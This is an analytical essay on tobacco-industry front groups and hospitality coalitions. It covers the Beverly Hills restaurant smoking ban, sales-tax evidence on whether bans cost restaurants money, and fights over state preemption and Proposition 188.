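Neil Chayet first approached Kraft Foods, which Philip Morris owned. *Hiding in the Shadows* quotes his warning that "food police" could use the same principle against caffeine or fat. In January 1997 a draft from the Philip Morris legal department compared disclosing cigarette flavourings to exposing the formulas of Coke, Pepsi and the sauce on a Big Mac.

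Two months later the company paid for a poll of 2,000 adults about several kinds of product. Roughly three-quarters of both smokers and non-smokers supported ingredient disclosure for tobacco. More than half of each group thought there was too little regulation of tobacco sales and marketing, but only 38% of smokers and 35% of non-smokers thought the same about food and product labelling. Philip Morris could conclude that it would do better defending all companies' recipes than only its own. *Hiding in the Shadows* suggests that the poll led the campaign to mention Big Macs, but the draft that mentions them predates the poll, so the company was probably testing an argument it already used.

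The food industry did little in public. Kraft suggested that the Grocery Manufacturers Association file a brief supporting the cigarette companies' lawsuit, and a draft exists, but nobody filed it. Fuel distributors and service station owners were among those who wrote to the state's health department, and the convenience stores issued a press release. Most of the businesses that acted sold cigarettes, and even they didn't testify at the public hearing. Philip Morris expected a "media circus", stayed away, and had Chayet warn the coalition that its members might get a hostile reception.

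The shops mainly feared that cigarette makers would stop selling in Massachusetts to protect their recipes. The convenience-store association said this would put its members out of business. But the cigarette makers would decide whether to withdraw, so the coalition's members were worried about something their own sponsor might do. The president of a petrol company raised a less likely concern, that disclosure would mislead smokers into thinking some brands were healthier.

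Philip Morris drew up a similar plan for Vermont that presented ice cream and pancake syrup recipes as being at risk, but the bill died in committee. The companies defeated the Massachusetts rules in court, so the coalition deserves little credit for the result.

### Get Government Off Our Back

Chayet's argument still began with cigarettes, but in 1994 R.J. Reynolds tried a cause it could promote without mentioning them. The company faced a Food and Drug Administration plan to regulate tobacco as a drug and the OSHA proposal to restrict smoking at work. In June it ran an advertisement in which a smoker said he would like to get the government off his back. In October a public relations firm, Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, proposed a coalition named after the slogan.

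*The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) reconstructs the coalition's history from about 200 documents. The first press release listed 11 supporters in North Carolina, six of which had the tobacco industry as a member. By early 1995 the coalition had a national list of 39 organizations, and the tobacco growers' associations were no longer on it. The list now included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Rifle Association, the Home School Legal Defense Association and a group of western forestry companies. It also included wholesalers and convenience stores, but among so many unrelated groups their presence no longer suggested that a cigarette maker was involved.

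At least 18 of the 39 had received tobacco money, and another three had grown out of groups that had received it. The remaining 18 had no known financial tie, though the records of such payments are incomplete.

The coalition asked its supporters to endorse a resolution calling for smaller government and fewer "needless regulations", which many of them already wanted. A home-schooling association could endorse this even though it had nothing to gain from defending smoking in offices and its members might have objected if it had. Reynolds could then use its supporters' endorsements against the rules that mattered to the company, and the coalition did concentrate on indoor smoking restrictions.

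The wider cause also made the sponsor harder to identify. Reporters ask whether a cigarette company is paying for a smokers' alliance, but almost any regulated industry might have paid for a campaign against regulation. Apollonio and Bero found no press report from the time that connected the coalition with Reynolds, even though the coalition's first press release had named tobacco growers.

In March 1995 the coalition held rallies in 12 states. Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator, Mario Diaz-Balart, to speak at one of them, with "no mention of tobacco" in the discussion. The company wrote opinion articles for people in the allied organizations to sign, and where possible it sent allies instead of its own lobbyists to oppose cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions. Some organizations asked to join without the company approaching them.

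Apollonio and Bero go beyond their evidence when they call the coalition an "unqualified success" that helped to derail both federal proposals. They acknowledge relying on documents and press reports rather than interviews with policymakers. The House of Representatives passed a freeze on new regulations in February 1995, and its wording almost matched the coalition's resolution. But Apollonio and Bero found no evidence that anyone had copied the resolution, and the new Republican majority had campaigned on cutting regulation. OSHA did not withdraw its proposal until December 2001, almost six years after Reynolds lost interest in the coalition.

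### Unions against cigarette taxes

Five years earlier, the Tobacco Institute had used a broad cause to recruit allies on the left. The Consumer Tax Alliance, formed in 1989, opposed reducing the federal deficit through excise taxes, which are taxes on particular products such as cigarettes, beer and petrol. Its supporters included the machinists' and sheet metal workers' unions and the American Agriculture Movement. They argued that such taxes fall hardest on people with modest incomes and that Congress should tax the rich and corporations instead.

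The alliance was part front group and part genuine interest group. Its members were established organizations that already held these opinions, but only a Tobacco Institute official and the lawyer for the Institute's joint committee with the unions could sign its cheques. For a round of television advertising in summer 1990, the Tobacco Institute contributed about $2.7 million, more than three-quarters of the money raised, and the Beer Institute gave $600,000. When a radio interviewer asked the alliance's director who funded it, he listed the unions and farm groups.

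The Tobacco Institute's money changed the alliance members' priorities more than their opinions. A union that wanted fairer taxes could have campaigned for a higher top rate of income tax, but the Institute was paying for advertisements about excise taxes. In the campaign's own polls, opposition to using excise taxes to reduce the deficit rose from 50% to 64% after the July advertisements. That October, President Bush and congressional leaders agreed to raise the top rate of income tax and to raise the cigarette tax by 8 cents a pack, half the increase the industry had feared. The alliance's influence on either decision is unknown.

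### Australian shops and vaping

In Australia, tobacco companies created one retailers' group and paid an existing one. Three of the companies put about A$5.4 million into the new group to fight plain cigarette packs. Tobacco Tactics' *Alliance of Australian Retailers* describes leaked papers showing that the industry employed the public relations firm running the campaign and approved who gave interviews.

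Philip Morris International (PMI) turned to the Australian Retailers Association (ARA), one of the country's largest trade bodies, for the campaign to let ordinary shops sell nicotine vapes. *Australian Retailers Association cancels secret tobacco contract* (Chenoweth, 2021) reported that the association signed a six-month contract worth A$250,000 in February 2020 with Burson Cohn & Wolfe, the successor to the firm that had organized the National Smokers Alliance. The association was paid under the contract, and ABC News' *Metadata reveals medical charity ATHRA received assistance from PR company* reports the firm's confirmation that the arrangement "involved a payment from PMI to the ARA".

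The association is believed to have had earlier contracts directly with Philip Morris. Chenoweth writes that the public relations firm became involved after board members grew uneasy about taking tobacco money. With the firm's help, the association set up a vaping committee in September 2019. The committee joined another lobby group in pressing for legalization and helped bring about a Senate inquiry.

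In 2020 a new chief executive, Paul Zahra, discovered the contract and was shocked. The board cancelled its renewal that August and closed the committee. Zahra said promoting vaping was not in the interests of the wider retail industry. His council's members included some of Australia's biggest brands. A clothing chain, for example, would gain nothing from selling vapes but could be hurt by a tobacco scandal.

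Convenience stores had more to lose by giving up. Their association had been a key member of the vaping committee, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Australian Association of Convenience Stores*. Within days of the cancellation, a smaller rival, the National Retail Association, was attacking the vaping rules. It chose a former head of the convenience-store association to lead its own campaign for legalization.

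*New image, same tactics* (Watts, Rose and colleagues, 2024) reports that that association later refused to tell a 2023 Senate inquiry how much tobacco and vaping money it had received. In June 2024 the Australian parliament banned ordinary shops from selling any kind of vape.

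## Revenue data: whether smoking bans cost restaurants money

The hospitality trade's alliance with the cigarette companies depended on the claim that smoking bans cost restaurants money. To persuade owners of this, the Tobacco Institute widely cited one figure, a 30% fall in business in Beverly Hills, California, in 1987.

### The Beverly Hills ban

The Beverly Hills city council voted 5 to 0 to ban smoking in restaurants, most shops and public meetings. The ban took effect on 3 April 1987 and made the city the second in America, after Aspen, Colorado, to have such a law. It exempted bars, hotel restaurants, private banquet rooms and outdoor tables. Barry Fogel, president of the Jacopo's restaurants, had predicted "a disaster for the city", which he described as very small and surrounded by Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills May Become 1st City in State to Ban Smoking* reported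 that the Chamber of Commerce, whose members included 74 restaurants, also opposed the plan.

The public relations firm that created the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association worked for the Tobacco Institute, according to PR Watch's *Tobacco Scams the Restaurant Industry*. Fogel was the association's president and Rudy Cole was its spokesman. On 7 April, four days after the ban began, the association gave the council a survey of about 30 of the city's 125 restaurants that found a 30% drop in customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Restaurateurs Say Smoking Ban Is Eating Into Business* lists owners' claims, including declines of 11.4% at La Famiglia and 50% at Romeo and Juliet. Council members answered that one weekend was too short a test, but one promised to reconsider if the owners could prove lasting hardship.

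The association also sued the city but failed to get the courts to block the ban. On 19 June it dropped the suit, and the city agreed to talk. By then Councilman Robert Tanenbaum, who had supported the ban, was "accepting their argument of an adverse financial impact", as the Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills Restaurant Group Drops Smoking Suit* (1987) quotes him. His colleague Max Salter, who had spent his life in retailing, was not convinced and said there were "a million reasons why business can go off". On 21 July the council allowed smoking indoors again in walled-off sections, and required restaurants with more than 50 seats to install separate ventilation. The association then fought those rules as too expensive, and in April 1988 a newly elected majority dropped the wall requirement and simplified the ventilation rules, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

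### The sales-tax records

California taxes restaurant sales, so the state had its own record of the restaurants' sales. Hobart, Shopland and colleagues (2020) report in *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control* that revenue rose by 2.4% while the ban was in force and did not increase after the council lifted it. The lack of an increase is the stronger evidence, because if the ban had removed 30% of sales, they should have risen by about 43% once smokers could return.

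The 2.4% gain means little by itself, because the ban lasted less than four months (one full quarter and three weeks of the next) and the change was not statistically significant. If the records included hotel restaurants and bars, where smoking was still legal, their sales would also have hidden part of any loss elsewhere. But the city's restaurants sold about $100 million of food and drink a year, so a 30% fall would have cut sales by about $7.5 million in one quarter, which would have been hard to miss.

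The Tobacco Institute nevertheless used the survey figure when it asked restaurant owners in an advertisement, "What if they passed a law that took away 30% of your business?" It attributed the number to owners who had experienced bans and offered to help readers fight new ones.

Fogel later changed sides. In a 1994 statement quoted in SourceWatch's *Beverly Hills Restaurant Association*, he said the association had not existed before the ordinance and the tobacco industry had organized it. He said the industry had also helped pay for the lawsuit and flown members by private jet to Rancho Mirage, California, to testify against a similar proposal. In 1991, when he learned that second-hand smoke caused cancer, he made all his restaurants smoke-free, including their bars and patios, and he said sales had risen since.

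Fogel misdated the ordinance to 1988, and by 1994 he wanted to discredit the campaign he had once led. But he was admitting something embarrassing, and Cole was open about similar funding. Cole later ran a restaurant group that opposed a ban in Los Angeles, and he told the Los Angeles Times for *Fighting Laws on Smoking With Proxies* (1991) that the group received tobacco money and that he would like "more money from them, not less". Fogel's account is therefore good evidence about who organized the association, but it does not suggest that he was lying in 1987 when he predicted a disaster.

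### Why the survey and the tax records disagreed

The association represented 41 owners, all of whom opposed the ban. It had little reason to look for restaurants that were doing well, and owners who wanted the council to relent had a strong reason to report the worst figures they could defend. Nobody checked the answers against tax records.

Four days were also far too few to judge the law's effect. Time's *Hands Up and Butts Out!* reported that business at the restaurant Mr. Chow was down 17% at first and 65% two nights later. The law was the same on both nights, so something else must have caused the difference. City officials suggested that tax deadlines and spring holidays had kept some diners away that April. La Famiglia's owner, who had reported a loss of 11.4% in the first week, put his loss at 32% about two months later. He may have lost more customers over time, or his estimate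 may have moved towards the widely quoted figure.

The survey also had no comparison city. In Bellflower, another California city with a restaurant smoking ban, restaurant sales rose slightly in 1991, but the city's consultant told officials that other cities he worked for had seen the same trend (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Without that comparison, supporters of the ban could have credited it with the increase, much as the Beverly Hills owners blamed their city's ban for a decline.

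Even accurate answers would not have supported the Tobacco Institute's advertisement. If the 30 restaurants really had lost 30% of their sales and were of average size, and the other 95 had lost nothing, restaurant sales across the city would have fallen by about 7%.

*The effect of ordinances requiring smoke-free restaurants on restaurant sales* (Glantz and Smith, 1994) avoided most of these problems. Glantz and Smith compared tax data from all 15 cities in California and Colorado that had smoke-free restaurant ordinances with data from 15 similar communities. The data covered 1986 to 1993, except for Aspen's, which began in 1982. They found no effect on restaurant sales. When they later extended the comparison to cities with smoke-free bars, they again found no significant effect.

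### Ninety-seven studies and their sponsors

By 2002 researchers and consultants in eight countries had produced enough studies for someone to compare the methods systematically. Scollo, Lal and colleagues (2003), in *Review of the quality of studies on the economic effects*, assessed 97 of them against four criteria:

- The study used objective data, such as tax receipts or employment statistics.
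- It included all the data after the law took effect and several years of data from before.
- It used statistical methods that separated the law's effect from long-term trends and random variation.
- It controlled for the general state of the economy.

| | Supported by the tobacco industry | Funded by others | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 31 | 60 | 6 |
| Concluded that bans caused or would cause losses | 29 | 0 | 6 |
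| Met all four criteria | 0 | 21 | 0 |

None of the 21 studies that met every criterion found a loss, and four found a gain. The abstract's claim that the tobacco industry supported every study that found a loss is slightly too strong. The reviewers could not trace the funding of six studies, and subtraction shows that all six were among the 35 that found a loss.

Poor methods cannot fully explain the industry's results, because 39 of the 60 studies funded by other bodies also failed at least one criterion, yet none of those found a loss. Studies based on people's impressions can be biased in either direction, depending on who is surveyed. Restaurant owners who fear a ban will predict losses, while non-smokers may say they would eat out more often.

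Glantz was one of the four reviewers, and his own studies were among those they graded. To limit bias, a student who knew neither the purpose of the review nor who had funded the studies classified each one independently. All three classifiers agreed on the conclusions of 96 of the 97 studies. Researchers who favoured bans might still have left unwelcome results unpublished. But sales-tax records are government data, and the tobacco companies could easily have paid for a thorough analysis of them. If bans really cut business by 30%, that analysis would have been worth far more to the companies than another survey of owners.

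### Later studies, and the harder case of bars and casinos

Hobart and colleagues cite a study of New York City's smoke-free law by Hyland and others. The study found that taxable sales at the city's eating and drinking places were 2.1% higher than two years before the law, while sales in the rest of the state fell by 3.8%. This makes a large loss from the law unlikely, but it does not prove that the law brought in customers, because the city's economy may have been growing faster for other reasons.

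Missouri law let restaurants keep smoking areas, but some cities banned smoking in all indoor workplaces. *Economic Effect of Smoke-Free Ordinances on 11 Missouri Cities* (Kayani, Cowan and colleagues, 2012) found that revenue at eating and drinking places rose in eight of the cities after the bans, and found no detectable effect in the other three.

Bars depend more on smokers than restaurants do, so a smoking ban is more likely to hurt their sales. Beverly Hills had exempted bars, so its tax records can't show how a ban affects them. Washington State banned smoking in bars and other indoor places in December 2005. *Smoke-Free Law Associated With Higher-Than-Expected Taxable Retail Sales for Bars and Taverns* (Boles, Dilley and colleagues, 2010) analysed six years of taxable sales, adjusting for inflation, the seasons and other economic factors. It found no immediate change in the first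 quarter of 2006 and significant growth through the end of 2007. The study had no comparison state, so unmeasured factors may have caused the growth, but a sudden loss of smokers should have shown up in the first-quarter sales.

Much less research exists on gambling, so casino owners who expect a ban to lose them money have less evidence against them than restaurant owners do. Only two of the 97 studies that Scollo and colleagues reviewed dealt with recreational venues. More recently, *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies* reviewed 37 studies of tourism, including some on casinos, and judged that only 13 had designs that could separate the effect of a ban from other causes. It criticized many of the studies that found losses for relying on managers' impressions without checking them against accounts. One study of a resort casino relied on anecdotes and had no firm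 financial data.

### Owners who may really have lost money

All these studies measure totals or averages, which can stay the same while individual owners lose money. Suppose a city has 125 restaurants, as Beverly Hills did, all with equal sales. If 25 of them lose 30% of their sales and the other 100 gain 7.5%, the city's total does not change. The 25 owners will notice their losses and complain to the council, while many of the other 100 will hardly notice the gain or will attribute it to something other than the ban.

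Some Beverly Hills owners acted as if their losses were real. The Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Smoking in Beverly Hills Fails to Clear Air in Restaurants* described Lou Saadat, an owner with many Middle Eastern customers who liked to smoke. He said business was down 35%. He laid off four workers and borrowed $40,000 to buy a liquor licence and build a bar area where smoking would be legal. He is unlikely to have taken on that debt just to help the tobacco industry. A linen supplier and a meat supplier also said Beverly Hills restaurants were ordering less.

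Diners could also leave Beverly Hills to eat elsewhere. Time reported that the Hamburger Hamlet there lost $3,000 while the same chain's restaurant in nearby West Hollywood gained as much. La Famiglia's owner complained that one smoker in a group could decide where everybody ate. These accounts help to answer a common industry argument, described in the International Agency for Research on Cancer's *Impact of smoke-free policies on businesses, the hospitality sector*, that owners would ban smoking voluntarily if it were good for business. An owner who is the only one to ban smoking may lose whole tables to the place next door, whereas a law that covers the entire area removes that alternative. Beverly Hills was small enough for diners to leave easily, so it is more persuasive that its tax records showed no fall in restaurant revenue.

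Bob Spivak, who was the association's president by November 1988, gave the Los Angeles Times a milder account than the advertisement's. He said restaurants had permanently lost some customers but gained new ones, and that "business is good".

### Forecasts before there were data

The council amended its ban three weeks after the end of the first full quarter under the law, probably before anyone could have analysed the tax returns. Glantz and Smith published their comparison seven years later. Anyone opposing a new rule, whether on smoking or on AI models, can predict losses that nobody can check until there are data.

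Supporters of the ban also had only a forecast, Councilman Benjamin Stansbury's prediction that publicity would draw non-smokers from other areas. Stansbury could not name these future customers, while the owners could point to a waiter who had lost his job. A council member who kept supporting the ban also risked being blamed for any restaurant that closed, whatever the reason. This probably helps explain why Tanenbaum gave way before seeing any revenue data, although fights between diners over cigarettes had also made the ban look unworkable.

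Restaurant owners elsewhere made similar predictions. While San Francisco was still considering a ban, the Golden Gate Restaurant Association estimated that it would cost the city's restaurants $12.8 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurant Smoking Bans Good for Business, Study Says*.

Beverly Hills prepared better in 2007, when it banned smoking in outdoor dining areas. It started the ban on 1 October, the beginning of a quarter, so that officials could compare tax revenue with past records, according to the Los Angeles Times article *For smokers, it's down and out in Beverly Hills*. After years out of public view, the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association reappeared to warn that customers would go elsewhere. SourceWatch traced the association's telephone number to Rudy Cole's home.

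## Case studies: what the coalitions won and lost

Restaurant owners in Beverly Hills took less than four months to persuade the city council to weaken a smoking ban, using loss figures that the city's tax records did not support. Elsewhere, tobacco companies and their allies also had to deal with health officials, legislatures, courts and voters, and had more mixed results.

### Boards of health

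In many parts of the United States, a local board of health can restrict smoking by regulation, without a vote of the city council. Dearlove and Glantz (2002), in *Boards of Health as Venues for Clean Indoor Air Policy Making*, concluded that this route was generally no easier than going through a council, although many campaigners had expected it to be because boards exist to protect health. They used newspaper articles, interviews and internal documents to identify 25 instances in which the tobacco industry opposed a board's regulations.

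The industry relied on accommodation campaigns, appeals to the legislature, and lawsuits, often with help from front groups or hospitality allies. An appeal to legislators could take the decision away from the board, and campaigners then had to fight in both places at once. In court, the industry could argue that the board had no authority over smoking.

The threat of a lawsuit made the hospitality trade's economic claims more useful. Dearlove and Glantz advise boards to consider only health, and to ignore predictions of lost business, if they want their rules to survive a court challenge. A board that exempts bars to protect their income is weighing health against commerce, which a judge may consider the legislature's job. An owner's warning about lost customers could therefore win an exemption that the industry's lawyers could then use to attack the whole rule.

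The industry usually lost its lawsuits against local tobacco ordinances, according to *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*. It was most likely to win where a preemption law explicitly reserved tobacco regulation for the state legislature.

The 25 cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate because Dearlove and Glantz looked for boards that the industry fought. This leaves out boards that acted without opposition and any that dropped a proposal before a fight began.

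### Two state laws for California

In California the industry's main problem was local councils. Glantz and Balbach (2000), in *Tobacco War*, count 195 smoking ordinances that communities passed or strengthened between 1989 and the start of 1995. By 1993 local laws had made workplaces smoke-free for nearly two-thirds of the state's workers. Glantz took part in many of these fights, so the book is partly a participant's account, but it quotes the companies' papers at length. According to one of them, a June 1991 memo, the Tobacco Institute was fighting 45 local battles in the state and was having to compromise.

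The companies wanted the state legislature to overrule the councils. In November 1990 Philip Morris flew Willie Brown, the speaker of the state Assembly, and several other legislators to New York for a secret meeting. Brown advised the company to seek a law that would preempt local rules while giving the "perception" of comprehensive regulation, and to appear to oppose that law. Health groups were watching for preemption and stopped the resulting bill in 1991.

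Two years later Terry Friedman, an Assembly member allied with the health groups, introduced a bill to make workplaces smoke-free statewide. The industry backed a weaker rival bill. Friedman's bill passed and the rival failed. Health campaigners were divided over Friedman's bill because it also preempted local laws. Glantz opposed it because he doubted that the legislature would stand up to the industry and pass a strong law.

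The California Restaurant Association backed a statewide smoking ban largely because it feared lawsuits from employees. A state law would reduce that risk without sending customers to neighbouring restaurants that still allowed smoking. The spread of local bans probably gave restaurants another reason to support it, because those in smoke-free cities would no longer compete with restaurants across the city line that allowed smoking.

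The Massachusetts Restaurant Association, by contrast, worked with the tobacco industry for years. *Strange bedfellows* (Ritch and Begay, 2001) reconstructs the relationship from company papers, testimony at public hearings, requests for injunctions, court decisions and economic impact studies. An established association can be useful in all of these settings because it can speak to a local board as an employer and ask a court for relief as an injured party. Massachusetts still ended up with a ban, as did California, where the restaurant association took the opposite side. Both are among the 28 states in the American Lung Association's *Smokefree Air Laws*. The association's help may have delayed the ban in Massachusetts, but two states are too few to tell.

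### Proposition 188

Philip Morris tried to bypass both the councils and the legislature. In a January memo, Merlo (1994) proposed suing San Francisco, creating a "flurry of legislative activity", and putting an initiative on the ballot. The aim was statewide preemption "with accommodation" for smokers. By May, Philip Morris and other supporters, including some bar, hotel and restaurant owners, had submitted 607,000 signatures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Industry Backs California Smoking Bill*. They needed about 424,000 valid ones.

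The measure, Proposition 188, would have repealed about 300 local ordinances and replaced the new state smoking ban, but a voter could easily have mistaken it for a ban. The official summary, *Smoking and Tobacco Products. Local Preemption. Statewide Regulation. Initiative Statute*, says that it banned public smoking "with significant exceptions". Restaurants could keep smoking sections, and people could smoke in private offices and, if the occupants agreed, in conference rooms. The measure left bars unregulated and exempted gaming clubs, bingo halls and racetracks. The legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote to amend it. The Los Angeles Times' *Decision ‘94 / Special Guide to California’s Elections* (1994) reported the Los Angeles County counsel's opinion that, under the measure, counties could no longer ban smoking even in museums, libraries and hospitals.

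Philip Morris hired a consulting group to organize Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, a front group that presented itself as a coalition of small businesses, restaurant owners and concerned citizens, according to CancerNetwork's *New Tobacco Industry Strategy Appear Anti Tobacco UCSF Study Concludes*.

The industry spent $18 million, 18 times as much as its opponents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Industry Power May Go Up in Smoke, Foes Say*. In November 1994, 70.7% of voters rejected Proposition 188. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 188, Public Smoking Ban Initiative (1994)* lists 2,490,156 votes in favour, so the industry spent about $7 for each of them. The state smoking ban took effect on 1 January 1995.

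### California's smoke-free bars

The ban took effect in bars three years later, on 1 January 1998. Within a month, owners across the state were complaining of lost business, and some customers were defying the law by smoking. The Los Angeles Times' *Behind Fuming Bar Owners Is Savvy, Well-Heeled Group* concluded that the complaints were real and that the National Smokers Alliance was organizing much of the campaign around them.

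The Alliance had reported income of $42 million between 1993 and 1996. It supplied bars with protest posters and with coasters on which customers could write their names and addresses for lawmakers to see. A Burson-Marsteller employee told bar owners which legislators to call. Philip Morris sent its own customers preprinted postcards and postage-paid envelopes. In Sacramento, 200 bar owners met on a tavern patio in front of reporters, with placards, some of which came from the Alliance.

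Although the Alliance claimed to represent smokers, Auxier said it preferred to work through businesses, which was "more effective from our viewpoint". Bar owners could describe a loss of income, and they did not object to the Alliance's help. Jim Keenan, who helped organize the Sacramento meeting, called the Alliance "the only group on our side". Another owner said he and his colleagues would have protested anyway, but that the Alliance made it easier to mobilize.

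The campaign's best result came in late January, when the Assembly voted to allow smoking in bars and casinos again until at least 2001. But by April a state Senate committee had killed one attempt to overturn the ban, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. UCSF's *Tobacco Industry Influence and Income on Decline in California* (1999) counts nine attempts by tobacco interests to repeal or delay the bar law, all of which failed.

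The law also caused less trouble than its opponents had claimed. Of the 8,200 establishments it covered in Los Angeles County, fewer than 5% had drawn complaints of non-compliance. *The new battleground* (Magzamen and Glantz, 2001) describes health campaigners organizing through the same political, grassroots and media channels as the industry.

A later survey found that about 75% of bar owners and employees supported the ban, according to California Healthline's *Most California Bar Employees, Customers Support State Smoking Ban, Report Finds*. The state health department, which wanted the law to succeed, commissioned the survey. But if the result is even roughly right, opponents of the ban could no longer organize the bar trade as a whole to push for repeal.

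### Spain and Latin America

Spain passed a law that closely resembled Philip Morris's accommodation programme. From January 2006, owners of bars and restaurants smaller than 100 square metres could choose whether to allow smoking, and larger ones could set aside smoking rooms. Schneider and colleagues point out that these rules match the company's "Traditional Hospitality" and "Courtesy of Choice" designs. Philip Morris had commissioned a study predicting that a proposed bill would reduce Spanish restaurant revenue by 7%.

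By 2011 at least nine European countries, including Spain, and five in Latin America had adopted similar exceptions, nationally or in particular regions. In 2008 Germany's constitutional court ruled that a complete ban would be lawful, but it also accepted smoking in one-room bars under 75 square metres if they served no prepared food and kept out minors. Most German states wrote this exception into law. In 2010 the Netherlands lifted its ban for bars of up to 70 square metres whose owners employed no staff. This exception covered more than 3,000 of about 5,500 Dutch bars and avoided the usual objection about waiters' exposure to smoke.

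A law that resembles Philip Morris's accommodation programme may not have come from it. Of the 14 countries that Schneider and colleagues list, eight had hosted the programme. The other six, including Austria, Germany and Switzerland, had not, and legislators looking for a compromise could have come up with the exemption for small bars on their own. A fair test would be whether the 47 countries that had the programme in 1999 were more likely to adopt partial bans than similar countries without it.

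In Latin America the companies extended accommodation from restaurants and hotels to workplaces and airport lounges. Sebrié and Glantz (2007), in *"Accommodating" smoke-free policies*, conclude that the most important outcome in several countries was "the prevention of meaningful smoke-free policies". Their sources, which were company documents, news reports and legislation, can show that the companies campaigned and that no strong law followed, but a country might have had no strong law even without the campaign.

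Neither Bavaria nor Spain kept its partial rules permanently. Bavaria became smoke-free after a referendum in 2010. Spanish legislators had favorable reports from Ireland and the United Kingdom and evaluations of their own law, and in January 2011 the country removed every exception for bars and restaurants. *The Perfect Storm*, a study of tobacco policy in Mexico, says that all of South America had 100% smoke-free environments by 2021, while Mexico lagged behind.

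### Preemption

Preemption laws have lasted longer. Florida passed the first one on tobacco in 1985, and six states had them by December 1990. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025) finds that 18 states prohibited local smoke-free workplace laws at some time between 1999 and 2021. Seven repealed the prohibition, and 11 kept it throughout. Michigan and New Hampshire still preempted local rules for restaurants and bars in 2021, so 13 states had one kind of preemption or the other that year.

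Other counts use broader definitions. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *States with Any Type of Preemption of Smokefree Air Laws* (2024) also lists Nebraska. A federal target-setting page, *Data Methodology*, gives 31 states for 2018 because it includes preemption of local rules on youth access and shop licences.

The effect of preemption depends on the state law that goes with it. Comparing the 13 states with the American Lung Association's February 2026 list of states with smoke-free laws divides them almost equally:

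| Preempted local indoor smoking rules in 2021 | States |
|---|---|
| On the 2026 list of smoke-free states | California, Connecticut, Michigan, South Dakota, Utah, Washington |
| Not on the list | Florida, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Virginia |

In the first six, a city loses little by being unable to pass its own law. In the other seven, the state has no such law and most cities cannot pass their own. West Virginia's state law is also weak, but its communities are free to pass local laws, which protect 65.1% of the population, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *What is Preemption?*.

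Local laws passed after repeals also suggest that preemption held back local action. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 after it ended. In Louisiana, all 21 local laws came after the repeal. Changing public opinion could have caused both the repeals and the new local laws, so preemption may not explain the whole difference.

Louisiana adopted preemption in the early 1990s and required businesses to post a smoking policy chosen by their employees. *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, a study of state debates on workplace smoking, found that most of the discussion in Louisiana was about accommodating smokers and that hardly anyone mentioned the health effects of second-hand smoke. Across the debates it examined, 83% of business representatives from outside the tobacco industry opposed new restrictions. Many represented the industry's traditional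 allies, such as restaurant and gaming associations.

These allies gave legislators a reason for preemption unrelated to cigarette sales, which was that local bans would hurt restaurants and bars. But the companies' own lobbyists may have done more to win preemption. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation, which campaigns against preemption, argues that tobacco companies need front groups and allies mainly in town politics and can approach state legislators directly. If so, the industry depended least on its coalitions when winning preemption, its most durable gain.

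### What delay was worth

A campaign that eventually lost could still pay for itself by delaying smoking bans. In 1993 the industry estimated that reduced smoking could cost it more than a billion dollars a year. If nationwide bans caused that loss, and the billion dollars was all profit and spread evenly over the year, each day without the bans would be worth about $2.7 million to the industry. The Pittsburgh accommodation campaign of 1989 cost $2–4 million, roughly the value of delaying nationwide bans by one day.

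Philip Morris paid for the campaign alone but would have saved only its own share of the profit. If it had two-fifths of the market, it needed a national delay of two to four days to recover what it spent.

But a campaign in one city cannot postpone bans everywhere. Pittsburgh had about 370,000 residents in 1990, or 0.15% of the American population, so its share of the $1 billion would have been about $1.5 million a year. As a purely local project, the campaign would have had to delay a ban in Pittsburgh for between 16 months and almost three years to repay the industry. It was a much better investment if it taught Philip Morris methods that would work elsewhere.

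The same reasoning helps explain why the company backed Proposition 188, which its consultant called "a very difficult, uphill fight" in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Giant Quietly Pushes Prop. 188* (1994). California has about an eighth of the country's people, so its share of the loss would be around $125 million a year, or somewhat less because Californians smoked less than other Americans. Even with a one in ten chance of winning, the company would break even on spending $18 million if victory kept the weaker law in place for about 17 months. The law could have lasted much longer, because amending it would have required a two-thirds vote.

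New South Wales shows how long a delay could last after the argument was nearly over. Senior politicians had been calling smoking bans in all workplaces "inevitable" since at least 2001, according to *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*. In 2005 the government chose July 2007 as the date for the ban in bars and clubs. After intense lobbying by the hospitality industry, it also defined "enclosed" so that people could keep smoking in areas with up to 75% of their sides and roof closed in. Politicians saw no significant group of voters demanding smoke-free bars, so they had little to gain by moving faster.

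### How much the coalitions contributed

Most of these fights ended in a ban. According to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, no American state had a comprehensive smoke-free law at the end of 2001. In 2026, 28 states were on the Lung Association's list. When a coalition succeeded, it usually only delayed a law, and the delay is hard to measure because nobody knows when the law would have passed without the coalition. North Dakota's legislators rejected workplace bans in 2001 and 2003, but the state is now on the list. The restaurant owners and gaming associations might have caused the delay, or the bills might have failed anyway.

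The choice of cases makes the coalitions look more important than they were. Researchers who study industry influence search company files for places where the companies were active. They are less likely to write about a town where a restaurant association complained, no tobacco company took part, and the council backed down anyway. Such a town would show how much opposition restaurants could produce without tobacco company support.

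The tobacco industry also tried to influence politicians directly. In California it spent $5.8 million on contributions and lobbying in 1991–92. By 1993 Willie Brown had received $474,217 in tobacco contributions, more than any other state or federal legislator. In 1997–98, during the fight over smoking in bars, the industry gave $848,635 to California politicians and parties and spent $3.4 million on lobbying. UCSF reports that legislators who received more money gave the industry more support, but companies also tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them.

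The New South Wales interviews suggest how businesses could have influence apart from donations. The two political advisers who played down donations said that the prospect of job losses mattered a great deal. One contrasted an industry lobbyist's forecast with a conversation about a relative whose whole business depended on a pub. The advisers had an obvious reason to deny that donations bought influence, but that does not make the job-loss argument less effective.

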